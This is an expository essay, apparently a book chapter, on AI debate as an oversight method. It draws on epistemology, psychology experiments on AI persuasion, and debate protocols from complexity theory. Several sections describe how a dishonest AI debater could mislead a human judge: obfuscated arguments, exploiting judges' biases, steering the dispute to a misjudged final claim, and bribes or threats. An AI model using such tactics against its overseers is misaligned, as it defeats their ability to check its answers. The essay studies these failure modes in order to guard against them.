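Philosophers have studied a more general form of the debate judge's problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe when the novice has no opinions about the subject, or doesn't trust those opinions enough to use them. Goldman compares the novice to a juror choosing between two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. It is less clear what the novice could check about an expert.

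When a novice listens to two experts argue, much of what they say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that it belongs to the experts' field and the novice has no way of knowing whether it is true. The novice may not understand the words, as with "left adjoints are unique", or may understand them but be unable to check the claim, as when a toxicologist says that a compound damaged the livers of rats. Even if both experts accept the same evidence, they may disagree about how strongly it supports the conclusion, and the novice will have trouble judging that too.

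The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks the layperson has some indirect evidence, and lists five sources of it. Most of them are little help when the two experts are copies of the same AI model, as they usually are in AI debate.

| Goldman's sources of evidence | When two copies of one model debate |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The judge has these, but may be unable to assess them. |
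| Agreement from other experts | More copies of the model are not independent of the first two. |
| Credentials and ratings by other experts | Both debaters have the same ones. |
| Interests and biases | Training gives both the same interest in winning. |
| Past record | Both debaters have the same one. |

Goldman himself warns against simply counting experts. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's credibility. A judge could consult a different AI model or a human specialist, but developers want to use debate for questions on which they have no reliable source of either kind.

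The arguments themselves can still help a novice who doesn't understand them. Suppose one expert has a rebuttal for everything the other says, while the other never answers back. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the best explanation may be that the first expert knows more, which would also make that expert more likely to be right. Goldman regards this as real but inconclusive evidence. He is more doubtful about speed and fluency, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can appear better informed than they are.

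In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) thinks that even the pattern of rebuttals is of little use. In public arguments over climate change, both sides have practised speakers with an answer to everything. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to always outshine a genuine expert who is not also good at debating. He makes a similar objection to relying on agreement among experts. Agreement counts for more when the experts reached their views independently, but scientists constantly and properly rely on one another's work. Telling when they do so too much takes knowledge of the field. Levy concludes that people can use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have, but the criteria don't help those who have no idea whom to trust.

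AI debate avoids part of this objection, because the honest debater has had the same training in persuasion as the dishonest one. If one of two equally skilled debaters can't answer an objection, it is more likely that its side has no good answer than that it lacks skill. In this respect the judge is better off than Goldman's novice, who has to infer which expert knows more from how they perform.

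However, the judge has to be able to tell when a debater has failed to answer. In Goldman's example, the weaker expert offers no rebuttal, but a debater trained to win will nearly always offer something that looks like one. When Bob says that the two free groups are isomorphic, Alice can reply that isomorphic things are still two things. A judge who counted replies would find the two sides level however long the debate lasted.

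Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one from scratch, since the listener can build on whatever both sides accept, such as the three premises in Irving and colleagues' original example. But a dishonest debater will agree only to what doesn't hurt its case. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks whether novices are in a hopeless position when all the experts may be biased or have different interests from theirs, and suggests that people are often in this position. A judge in an AI debate knows that at least one debater may be trying to mislead them, but not which one.

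### Does a failure count if nobody could have understood?

Trouche and colleagues argue that when participants fail because they lack a concept, the outcome "can hardly be an indictment of our abilities to recognize good arguments", since nobody can expect them to discover Bayes' theorem or angular speed during a discussion. They add that the wrong answer in Levin and Druyan's problem may even have reflected a better grasp of physics than the "right" one, since people have defended wrong physical theories for very good reasons throughout history.

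This is a reasonable defence of a theory about how people weigh reasons. The children may have listened fairly, compared what each side said and accepted the argument that was better by the standards they had. Nobody had taught them about angular speed, so it would be unfair to call them biased or lazy.

Researchers could use this defence to excuse any failure after the fact, by saying that the listeners must have lacked some concept. They can guard against this with the test that Trouche and colleagues used for the stamp problem, explaining the solution plainly and then checking whether people can solve a new version. The children could do so about as often as they did for the other problems, so a missing concept is a poor explanation for the groups that got it wrong. The same test would show whether Levin and Druyan's 13-year-olds could understand an explanation of angular speed. Researchers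 can run it only where they already know the correct answer.

Under this defence, careful and fair judges can also reach the wrong verdict when they lack knowledge, which is the case that matters most for AI debate. If the judge rules for Alice after listening carefully and without bias, training rewards Alice just as much as it would after a careless ruling. Even if Mercier and Sperber are entirely right about reasoning, people could still be unreliable judges of the questions for which developers want debate.

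Trouche and colleagues have in mind discussions in which nobody understands the problem. A debate judge has an advantage over these groups, because an AI debater may understand the problem very well and can try to teach the missing concept. More than half of the ten-year-olds could solve a new version of the stamp problem after a single explanation from the experimenter, but no opponent was telling them that the explanation was wrong.

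## The theory enters the case for AI debate, from 2018

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Training takes far more debates than people have time to judge, so they suggested teaching another model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most debates. If judging is easier, this model can be less capable than the debaters and can learn from fewer examples. In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said that if judging were not easier, developers would need a judge with human-level abilities before they could train the debaters. They would first have to make that judge trustworthy, which is the problem they wanted debate to solve.

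### Strong judges and weak judges

Irving and colleagues didn't assume that people are good enough judges. They worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, which may also have misled the Argentinian students who discussed invalid arguments. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to correct it, because his argument may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, or finding out which people and which kinds of question produce reliable verdicts.

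Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. Debaters gain by pointing out a judge's bias if the judge will then give it up. If the judge likes to hear the bias confirmed, they gain by confirming it, and training makes them better at doing so. Irving and Askell therefore suspect that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability.

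Training could produce a threshold. If honest answers win 55% of debates on some kind of question, training favours honesty on all questions of that kind. If they win only 45%, it favours dishonesty on all of them. Irving and Askell call the threshold only an intuition, and they don't know which side of it people are on. They add that it may differ from question to question, in which case a debater could learn to be honest on some subjects and dishonest on others.

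Irving and Askell also hope researchers can find or train "superjudges", an idea modeled on Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, which found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. But researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions with known answers, so developers would have to rely on the skill carrying over to other questions. Irving and Askell think the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over even where knowledge of a subject doesn't.

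### Ngo's case for optimism

Ngo brought in Mercier and Sperber's theory when he explained in 2021 why he had changed his mind about debate. He had thought it impractical because debates between people aren't very good at reaching the truth. One reason he changed his mind was that AI debaters may be able to foresee how every line of argument would go, which people can't. He compared them to human debaters who can each consult a large team of experts before every statement. A debater with that much help should rarely make even a small mistake by accident, so the judge can treat any mistake as a deliberate lie and rule against the debater who made it. An honest debater would sometimes lose through bad luck, but developers can run the same debate many times.

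Ngo's other reason came from psychology. If people evolved to reason in order to win arguments, then overconfidence and similar failings don't show that reasoning is a weak tool, because evolution favoured some of them for helping people argue. People still reason well enough to understand complicated areas of science. He concludes that debate could lead to the truth fairly well even if training doesn't reward exactly the right thing. He adds that debate only needs to be good enough to detect catastrophes, which should be easier than settling every subtle question.

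The success of science is weaker support than it seems, because scientists seem to owe much of it to experiments rather than to their skill at judging arguments. Ngo himself writes that people debated for thousands of years and gained little knowledge except in mathematics, and that progress came quickly once they also tested predictions. He therefore wants AI debaters to make predictions that others can check, which is a sensible addition. Mathematics, the exception, is also the subject in which a person with the right answer can best prove it to others.

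Ngo reasons from how well human reasoning works overall. The production–evaluation asymmetry suggests a more specific argument for trusting human judges:

1. People evaluate other people's arguments better than they produce their own.
2. When people evaluate arguments, they tend to favour true conclusions over false ones.
3. In a debate, AI systems produce the arguments, so people only have to evaluate them.
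4. People still favour true conclusions when the arguments are as persuasive as AI systems can make them and the questions are beyond the judge's own knowledge.

If the second, third and fourth premises are true, human judges will usually side with the debater who is right. The third is true by design. The experiments on puzzles support the first and, for problems that listeners can check, the second.

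The second premise does not follow from the first. In the second experiment by Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, people showed no sign of telling their valid answers from their invalid ones until they mistook their own reasons for a stranger's. If they had then rejected 50% of the reasons for valid answers and 52% of those for invalid ones, they would still have evaluated arguments better than they produced them. But if they had judged equal numbers of both kinds, only 51% of the arguments they accepted would have been for valid answers.

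Mercier's description of people as objective and demanding evaluators doesn't close this gap either. A judge who decided by coin toss would be objective, and one who rejected nine out of ten arguments regardless of quality would be demanding, but neither could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones.

If 10,001 judges were each right 51% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. Irving and Askell mention this effect, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, and note that it also makes slightly bad judgment worse. If each judge were right 49% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 98% of the time. But judges who read the same debate don't make independent mistakes. A dishonest debater gains most from an argument that misleads nearly everyone, and adding more judges can't correct that.

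### Laboratory listeners and debate judges

The fourth premise applies laboratory results to a rather different situation. The table compares a judge in an AI debate with the participants in the two main kinds of experiment.

| | Member of a discussion group | Reader of a printed argument | Judge of an AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Has an answer and defends it | Has an answer and can change it | Third party, perhaps with no opinion |
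| Able to reply | Yes | No | Only if the rules allow questions |
| Who argues | Peers who mostly believe what they say | Earlier participants who mostly believed what they wrote | AI systems that training rewards for winning |
| Where the arguments come from | Whatever comes to the members' minds | Reasons that participants gave for their own answers | Training that favours whatever has won before |
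| Opposing case | From any member who disagrees | Usually none | From an equally capable debater |

Irving and Askell tried a few debates between people and saw how much it matters whether the judge can reply. In one, on a question in theoretical computer science, a layperson followed the debate but said little, and then declared the dishonest debater the winner. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let one judge ask questions throughout and then showed the transcript to other judges.

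Questions also reveal how the judge thinks, which can help a debater exploit the judge's biases. Irving said in the interview that experiments should give the debaters as much information as possible anyway. He argued that developers perhaps shouldn't use debate if it is safe only while the debaters know little about the judge.

The debaters' motives are harder to change. Irving and colleagues titled one section "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but nobody can define honesty precisely enough for that. Without such a definition, debaters who shared a reward could agree on lies that fit together, and neither would have a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues kept the competition because it gives each debater a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

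That competition is also the debate judge's one clear advantage over someone reading a printed argument. The rest of the comparison mostly favours the laboratory participants, especially the row on where the arguments come from.

### Searching for whatever persuades

Yudkowsky also argued, in a comment on Ngo's post, that human judgment can withstand only a limited amount of search. He imagines an AI system trained to search for sentences that a person will rate highly, on a scale from 1 to 100, for how good and useful they seem. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones evolved among human persuaders, so he expects it to be about strong enough to cope with them but to fail against a system that searches much harder. Mercier and Sperber's account leads to a similar worry, because if listeners became vigilant in response to human speakers who tried to mislead them, that vigilance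 did not evolve to handle a better persuader.

Yudkowsky explains the problem with some simple statistics. Think of an argument's apparent quality as its true quality plus the judge's error. Suppose that both parts follow a bell curve with an average of zero and that neither depends on the other. Someone who picks an argument because of its high score is partly picking it for its quality and partly for the error. On average,

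true quality = score × (variance of true quality) / (variance of true quality + variance of error),

where variance measures how widely something spreads around its average. If both variances are 1, an argument with a score of 3 has a true quality of 1.5 on average, and the other 1.5 is error. If the error has a variance of 10, an argument with a score of 11 has a true quality of only 1.

On these assumptions, the search still helps somewhat, because an argument with a true quality of 1 is better than average. Yudkowsky's more serious worry is that judges may make much larger errors about some kinds of argument than about others. Suppose true quality and error both have a variance of 1, but one argument in a thousand also contains a trick that adds 10 to its score without improving its quality. Someone who compares a dozen arguments has about a 1% chance of seeing the trick, but someone who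 compares a million will find about a thousand examples, and the highest-scoring argument will almost certainly be one of them.

His own example is an early search engine that ranked pages by how often they contained the word people searched for. This worked well for omelet recipes until people selling other things filled their pages with the word "omelet". The ranking seemed reliable only because nobody had yet tried to exploit it. By the same reasoning, experiments in which people write down their honest reasons can't show how well listeners would resist someone searching for their weaknesses.

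Ngo agreed with the objection and said it was one of his reasons for being interested in debate. He hoped debate would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments than they otherwise could. He expected it to fail eventually, but hoped researchers would first use it to find a better method of keeping AI systems safe. He said he had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified.

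One way to limit the search would be to stop training once a system argues about as well as a person, and then run many copies of it. Another commenter, Ofer, doubted that this would be easier, because a system that is both human-level and honest may be a much narrower target for training than one that gets the highest possible rating by any means.

Yudkowsky's imaginary system also has no opponent. In a debate, the other side searches just as hard and can warn the judge about a trick. Irving and colleagues rely on this when they discuss an AI system that might manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. They think one short sentence is unlikely to be enough to manipulate the judge, so short statements would give the opponent time to point out the attempt. But the opponent can search for tricks too, so having one doesn't remove the problem. If both sides search equally hard, the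 result depends on whether human errors help false answers more than true ones, which Yudkowsky's model doesn't settle.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected to the comparison with Go, where people know the rules and need a computer only to search through more moves than they can consider themselves. To use debate for moral questions in the same way, people would have to know the rules of moral argument so that they could recognise a good move, and Steiner doubts that they do. If people's verdicts sometimes conflict with what they would want on reflection, the search will find those cases. Developers could try to correct the judges first, but then the AI system's safety would come from that correction, and debate would only search for answers that people approve of.

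When someone suggested limiting debates to physics and mathematics, Steiner agreed that the questions would be more objective but thought the outcome would still depend on how well people judge arguments. A debater might still win by what we would consider cheating.

### AI systems that argue for false answers

In 2021, researchers had little evidence about how people respond when an AI system argues for something false. Several large experiments have since tested this. Most used an AI system without an opponent, so they bear on the second and fourth premises rather than on debate as a whole.

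In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some people answered alone, while others chatted with a persuader who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. A follow-up with somewhat different questions used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. The last two columns of the table show the estimated share of wrong answers that true arguments corrected and the estimated share of right answers that false arguments changed to wrong ones.

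| Persuader | Accuracy alone | With true arguments | With false arguments | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 26% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 34% | 23% |

With all three persuaders, true arguments corrected a larger share of wrong answers than the share of right answers that false arguments spoiled. Claude's true arguments, for example, raised accuracy by 12.2 points when 29.8% of answers would otherwise have been wrong, so they corrected about 41% of the mistakes. This is some support for the second premise. But many people who answered trivia questions correctly presumably knew the answers already, so they could reject a false argument without evaluating it.

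Claude was also more persuasive than the paid people in both directions, correcting more mistakes and causing more of them.

People did become warier of the AI systems. Claude's success with false arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with true ones didn't clearly change. When someone stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, that person agreed with Claude less often afterwards. People seem to have noticed when the model was wrong on questions they could answer, and then trusted it less on others. A debate judge could learn to distrust a debater in the same way, but that doesn't help much if both debaters are copies of the same model.

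Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used harder questions, mostly about physics and probability. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions and got 49% right, about the same as guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a model from OpenAI, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, which was about a question the student felt unsure of, the model always argued against the student's answer.

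The model changed the minds of 76% of the students who had been wrong and 82% of those who had been right. Accuracy on this question fell from 51% to 47%. These differences could be due to chance, but true answers showed no sign of an advantage. By contrast, none of the 44 people who started with the correct answer to the marriage puzzle gave it up. However, most of them could explain the answer, and the arguments against it were sincere.

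Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true answers only when participants were already very confident. Someone who is confident and right often knows the reason, and can compare it with the AI system's argument. A debate judge facing a question beyond their knowledge is more like the participants who were unsure.

The students' questions also had answers that an expert could demonstrate, since probability has rules as definite as those of Go. But those rules are little help to a judge who doesn't know them, so Steiner's objection applies to more than morality.

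Feedback made a large difference. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed 67% of the advice from an adviser that had always been right and 21% from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed 38% of the reliable adviser's advice and 48% of the unreliable one's. The people in Liu and colleagues' quiz may have become warier because they knew more of the answers. Developers want debate for questions on which the judge would have neither feedback nor the answers.

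Yudkowsky's worry about search is harder to test, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) carried out something like such a search, on a very small scale, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 AI models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in Britain and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. In one part of the study, some of the models generated at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and a separate model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

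Other ways of making the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate. The average across the whole study was about six claims per conversation, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

People responded to the number of claims, and accuracy declined as a side effect. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded them, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. The overall result is milder than the breakdown Yudkowsky predicts, but it fits his account of a score that can rise without quality improving. The study can't show whether people were drawn to false conclusions, because many of the issues were political questions without a correct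 answer.

In a debate, the opponent could attack one of those six or seven claims. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if even one flaw is exposed, since otherwise a debater could make more claims than anyone has time to answer. They admit that judges may find this rule unintuitive. A judge who learns that one point was misleading may still believe another that is more convincing.

Limiting the length of messages may help too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems changed people's political opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. In a later test, the researchers made an AI system write messages of about 50 words at human speed, and it did no better than debaters who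 had practised against it. The experiment didn't compare true arguments with false ones, but it does show that ordinary participants in the earlier laboratory studies faced weaker persuaders than a debate judge would. The AI systems of late 2026 are also more capable than most of those in these experiments.

In one of the recent experiments, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told AI systems to mislead people, and the systems increased people's belief in conspiracy theories. Some of these people then immediately received a correction of the false claims, and they typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. AI systems that argued against conspiracy theories were also more likely to produce very large changes of mind than those that argued for them. These results are encouraging for debate,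 where one side is supposed to rebut the other's lies. But the correction came last, and the misleading AI system had no chance to dispute it.

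## Asking the judge to recognise one step, 2018 to 2026

Irving and colleagues' main reply to the worry that people can't recognise a correct argument is that a judge may not need to follow most of an argument to rule on it correctly. If Alice argues for a false conclusion, her argument goes wrong somewhere, and Bob can point to the place. Alice then has to defend that part in more detail, Bob attacks the weakest piece of her defence, and the dispute narrows until the judge only has to rule on one small claim.

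### Finding one wrong number

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the sum of eight numbers: 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 1 and 8. The correct total is 36, but Alice says 37. In each round, Alice splits the disputed total into two subtotals, the judge checks that they add up to that total, and Bob says which subtotal is wrong.

| Round | Alice's disputed claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
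| 1 | All eight numbers add up to 37 | 17 for the first four, 20 for the last four | The 20 |
| 2 | The last four add up to 20 | 10 for the 4 and the 6, 10 for the last two | The second 10 |
| 3 | The last two add up to 10 | 1 and 9 | The 9 |

The judge looks at the last number, sees an 8 and rules for Bob. Alice could have put the error elsewhere, but she couldn't have avoided it, because two correct subtotals would have given the correct total.

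Each round halves the list, so a list of n numbers takes log₂ n rounds. Eight numbers take three rounds, 1,024 take ten, and about a million take twenty. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the primes below a very large limit. The judge only has to add and subtract in each round, then check at the end whether a single number is prime.

Arguments in words can also narrow to a single point. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one AI system that has written a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer says one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a shared software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different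 version. A person can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

### What two perfect debaters could settle

Complexity theory measures how much this adds. A judge who can only carry out quick checks is one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI system gives an answer and evidence for it, this judge can settle questions in NP, where a "yes" comes with a proof short enough to check. Irving and colleagues showed that with two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

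One such question is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limited number of turns. A written proof would seem to need an answer to every move the opponent might make, which is too many to list. In a debate, Alice and Bob play only one game. The general proof turns every question in PSPACE into a game of this kind. Alice makes the first statement, the two take turns, and the judge runs a check at the end. If Alice can always make the check come out as "yes", whatever Bob replies, she wins with perfect play. Otherwise, Bob wins with perfect play.

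The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge in the proof is a computer program that always carries out the check correctly and has no opinion about the conclusion. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and worry that it may not carry over to human judges. In a debate of 100 statements, for example, a person might be able to follow only three at a time. That would be enough in theory, since an amateur can check a game of Go move by move, but they suspect that people would find judging this way unnatural and make more mistakes.

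Extra rounds have so far shown little sign of helping AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a single critique gave most of the benefit of debate on programming and logic problems, and that removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

### What the judge still has to recognise

Narrowing a debate to one step greatly relaxes Laughlin and Ellis's recognition condition. People who can't solve a problem no longer have to recognise the whole solution, but they still have to recognise whether one step of it is right. In the dispute over the left adjoint, Alice and Bob have narrowed a proof of thousands of pages to one short sentence, and the judge still can't tell who is right.

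Judges also miss steps they could have checked. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) examined debates between people in which human judges picked the wrong answer. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater played to a false intuition. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined twelve debates about logic problems that an AI judge got wrong. Eleven of the mistakes came from the judge's own faulty logic, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw.

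### Errors that nobody can find

Bob could find the mistake in Alice's sum because he could add up each half himself. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described arguments whose mistakes he couldn't find this way. They had run debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and had changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or exploiting ambiguous words. But dishonest debaters could still build what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

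For example, a computer can quickly show that a number hundreds of digits long isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which. He can only guess, and guess again each time Alice splits the range. If just one half is false each time, his chance of reaching the error after ten splits is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If he guesses wrong at any point, the judge checks a range that has no factors in it, and Alice wins.

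Bob could tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Barnes and Christiano think Bob might solve this problem in this case by convincing the judge that factors are much harder to find than flaws in the test he used. They found no such solution for the physics questions.

Their recipe for an obfuscated argument is quite general. The debater picks a claim that would support the answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, argues that the claim implies the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has assumed so many false things that the wrong answer is easy to defend.

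Splitting an argument into small steps also requires the judge to be more exact about each one. Two honest physics arguments already had about 30 claims each when they were less than half written out. The largest disagreement about any final claim was over whether it was practically certain or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, a requirement Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

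They conclude that we can trust a debate only if the argument is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or sturdy enough that it fails only if many steps are wrong. Much of what experts know fits neither description. Their concepts let them reason in a few steps, as when a mathematician treats "unique up to isomorphism" as one step, but the same reasoning can become enormously long when they spell it out for a layperson.

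### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a remedy in which Alice writes out her full argument in steps that a person could check, Bob points to one of them, and people judge only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to go through the argument once, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

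People don't always agree, so a version of the protocol works with probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because its method is flawed. She estimates that three quarters of human raters would see the flaw. If Bob objects, the researchers ask the raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate. The guarantee holds only if small shifts in people's answers have a limited effect on the final conclusion, and more sensitive conclusions require more human judgments.

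This avoids obfuscated arguments because Bob can search every step. However, Alice must be able to write an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a very powerful AI system might reach answers for which no such argument of manageable length exists. The protocol is therefore least useful where the AI system's concepts are furthest from the judge's.

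### Doubting an argument without finding the flaw

Prover–estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, lets Alice leave most of her argument unwritten, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of these is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
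4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until it is small enough for a person to judge.

Alice scores points according to how far off Bob's estimate was, provided she got the direction right. Suppose she offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The claim Alice picks is probably true, so he is off by only ten percentage points, and by about one if she repeats the trick. She therefore scores almost nothing from an error that neither of them can find.

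Honest debaters lose if their arguments are unstable, even if they are correct. An argument is unstable when small changes in the probabilities of its claims can make a large difference to the conclusion. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten independent claims to be true. Bob can give each of them 95%, which leaves the conclusion with only a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰), and Alice can object only that he is five points too low on any one claim. The protocol therefore guarantees her a good score only if her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every claim that might come up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because they see no way to tell correct unstable arguments from false ones.

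The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy has to be fitted to Alice's. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

### How many human judgments does a debate need?

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Bob either picks one of Alice's smaller claims to dispute or shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses at once. Suppose the two sides agree that a statistical method is justified if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Consider two claims that Alice might make:

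- **66 of the 99 papers support it.** If the method isn't justified, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. A paper picked at random from the 66 exposes her about a quarter of the time, and sixteen random picks expose her about 99% of the time.
- **50 of the 99 papers support it.** A single false one is enough to reverse the majority. A random pick finds it only 2% of the time, so Bob might have to check all 50. He can object that the claim is too sensitive and win.

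Debate saves more checking when each paper's soundness is also open to debate. With three layers of 99 claims, there are 99³, or nearly a million, final claims to check. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each layer, he reaches a false final claim in one debate out of 4³, or 64. Unlike in prover–estimator debate, honesty is the best strategy here on every question and against any opponent.

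*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob gives the location of one error. If there are about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits (ones and zeros): 20 for the location and three for the step's result and its two inputs. The paper proves that, for any question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This is very little reading, but the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it does not address how hard a step is to judge.

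Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can work with substantially fewer human judgments than theirs if it treats human judgment as a black box, only asking questions and receiving answers. To do better, designers would have to know something about how people reach those answers. Evidence about which kinds of claim people judge well might therefore help theorists too.

### When the judge is wrong about the last step

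These protocols all rely on the judge's verdict on the final step. In the caffeine example, Alice has to predict what people will say, so if three quarters of the raters see a flaw that isn't there, she wins by predicting that three quarters will see one. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open the problem of what happens when human judgment is wrong about some of the questions.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe. According to the sketch, random errors should average out during training. Systematic errors are more worrying, for instance when a claim plays on people's biases or emotions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that Anthropic's research agenda identifies the same weakness.

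Narrowing makes such errors more dangerous because the debaters influence where the dispute ends. Suppose people reliably misjudge 1% of small claims. If the final claim were picked at random, 1% of verdicts would be wrong. But a sound argument with 1,000 steps will contain about ten claims that people misjudge, and the chance of it containing none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000. A dishonest Bob needs to find only one, and training would reward him for the kind of search that Yudkowsky warned about.

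Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) study this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, they show that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and argue that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. They consider it crucial that judges are reliable on the worst claim a debater could steer them towards, since good average performance doesn't protect against errors on that claim.

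It is easy to see why diversity would help. Suppose each of five judges misjudges 1% of claims, but which claims one judge gets wrong has nothing to do with which ones the others do. A majority of them would then misjudge only about one claim in 100,000, and an argument of 1,000 steps would have about a 1% chance of containing one. However, Voudouris and colleagues expect juries to fail when their members share a bias, and people share many. (Carro and colleagues' own experiments with panels had mixed results.)

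As another remedy, the safety case sketch suggests letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to get wrong. This would need a safeguard, since a debater about to lose has an incentive to say that the judge can't be trusted with the question. Debaters might also influence the judge without arguing. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions bribes and threats, which can work even if the debater can't carry them out, as long as the judge believes them.

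### Questions that may not divide into steps

Debaters can narrow a dispute only if they agree on a rule for deriving the large claim from the small ones, such as addition or a majority vote. Irving and colleagues doubt that such a rule always exists when an answer depends on many weak pieces of evidence.

Suppose the odds that a suspect is guilty are 1 to 100, and investigators then find ten independent clues that point to the suspect. If each clue doubles the odds, they rise to about 10 to 1, which is a 91% chance of guilt. If each clue multiplies them by only 1.5, the chance is 37%. The verdict depends on whether a typical clue multiplies the odds by 2 or by 1.5, and hardly any judge could tell which is right for a single clue, such as a muddy footprint. The debaters may also disagree about whether the clues are independent, which nobody can settle by looking at one clue.

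Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that this would need testing, because people often find arguments about probabilities hard to judge. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Alice would probably lose with a case this sensitive, even if the suspect were guilty. An honest debater might do better to argue that the evidence can't settle the question, and Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this when it is justified.

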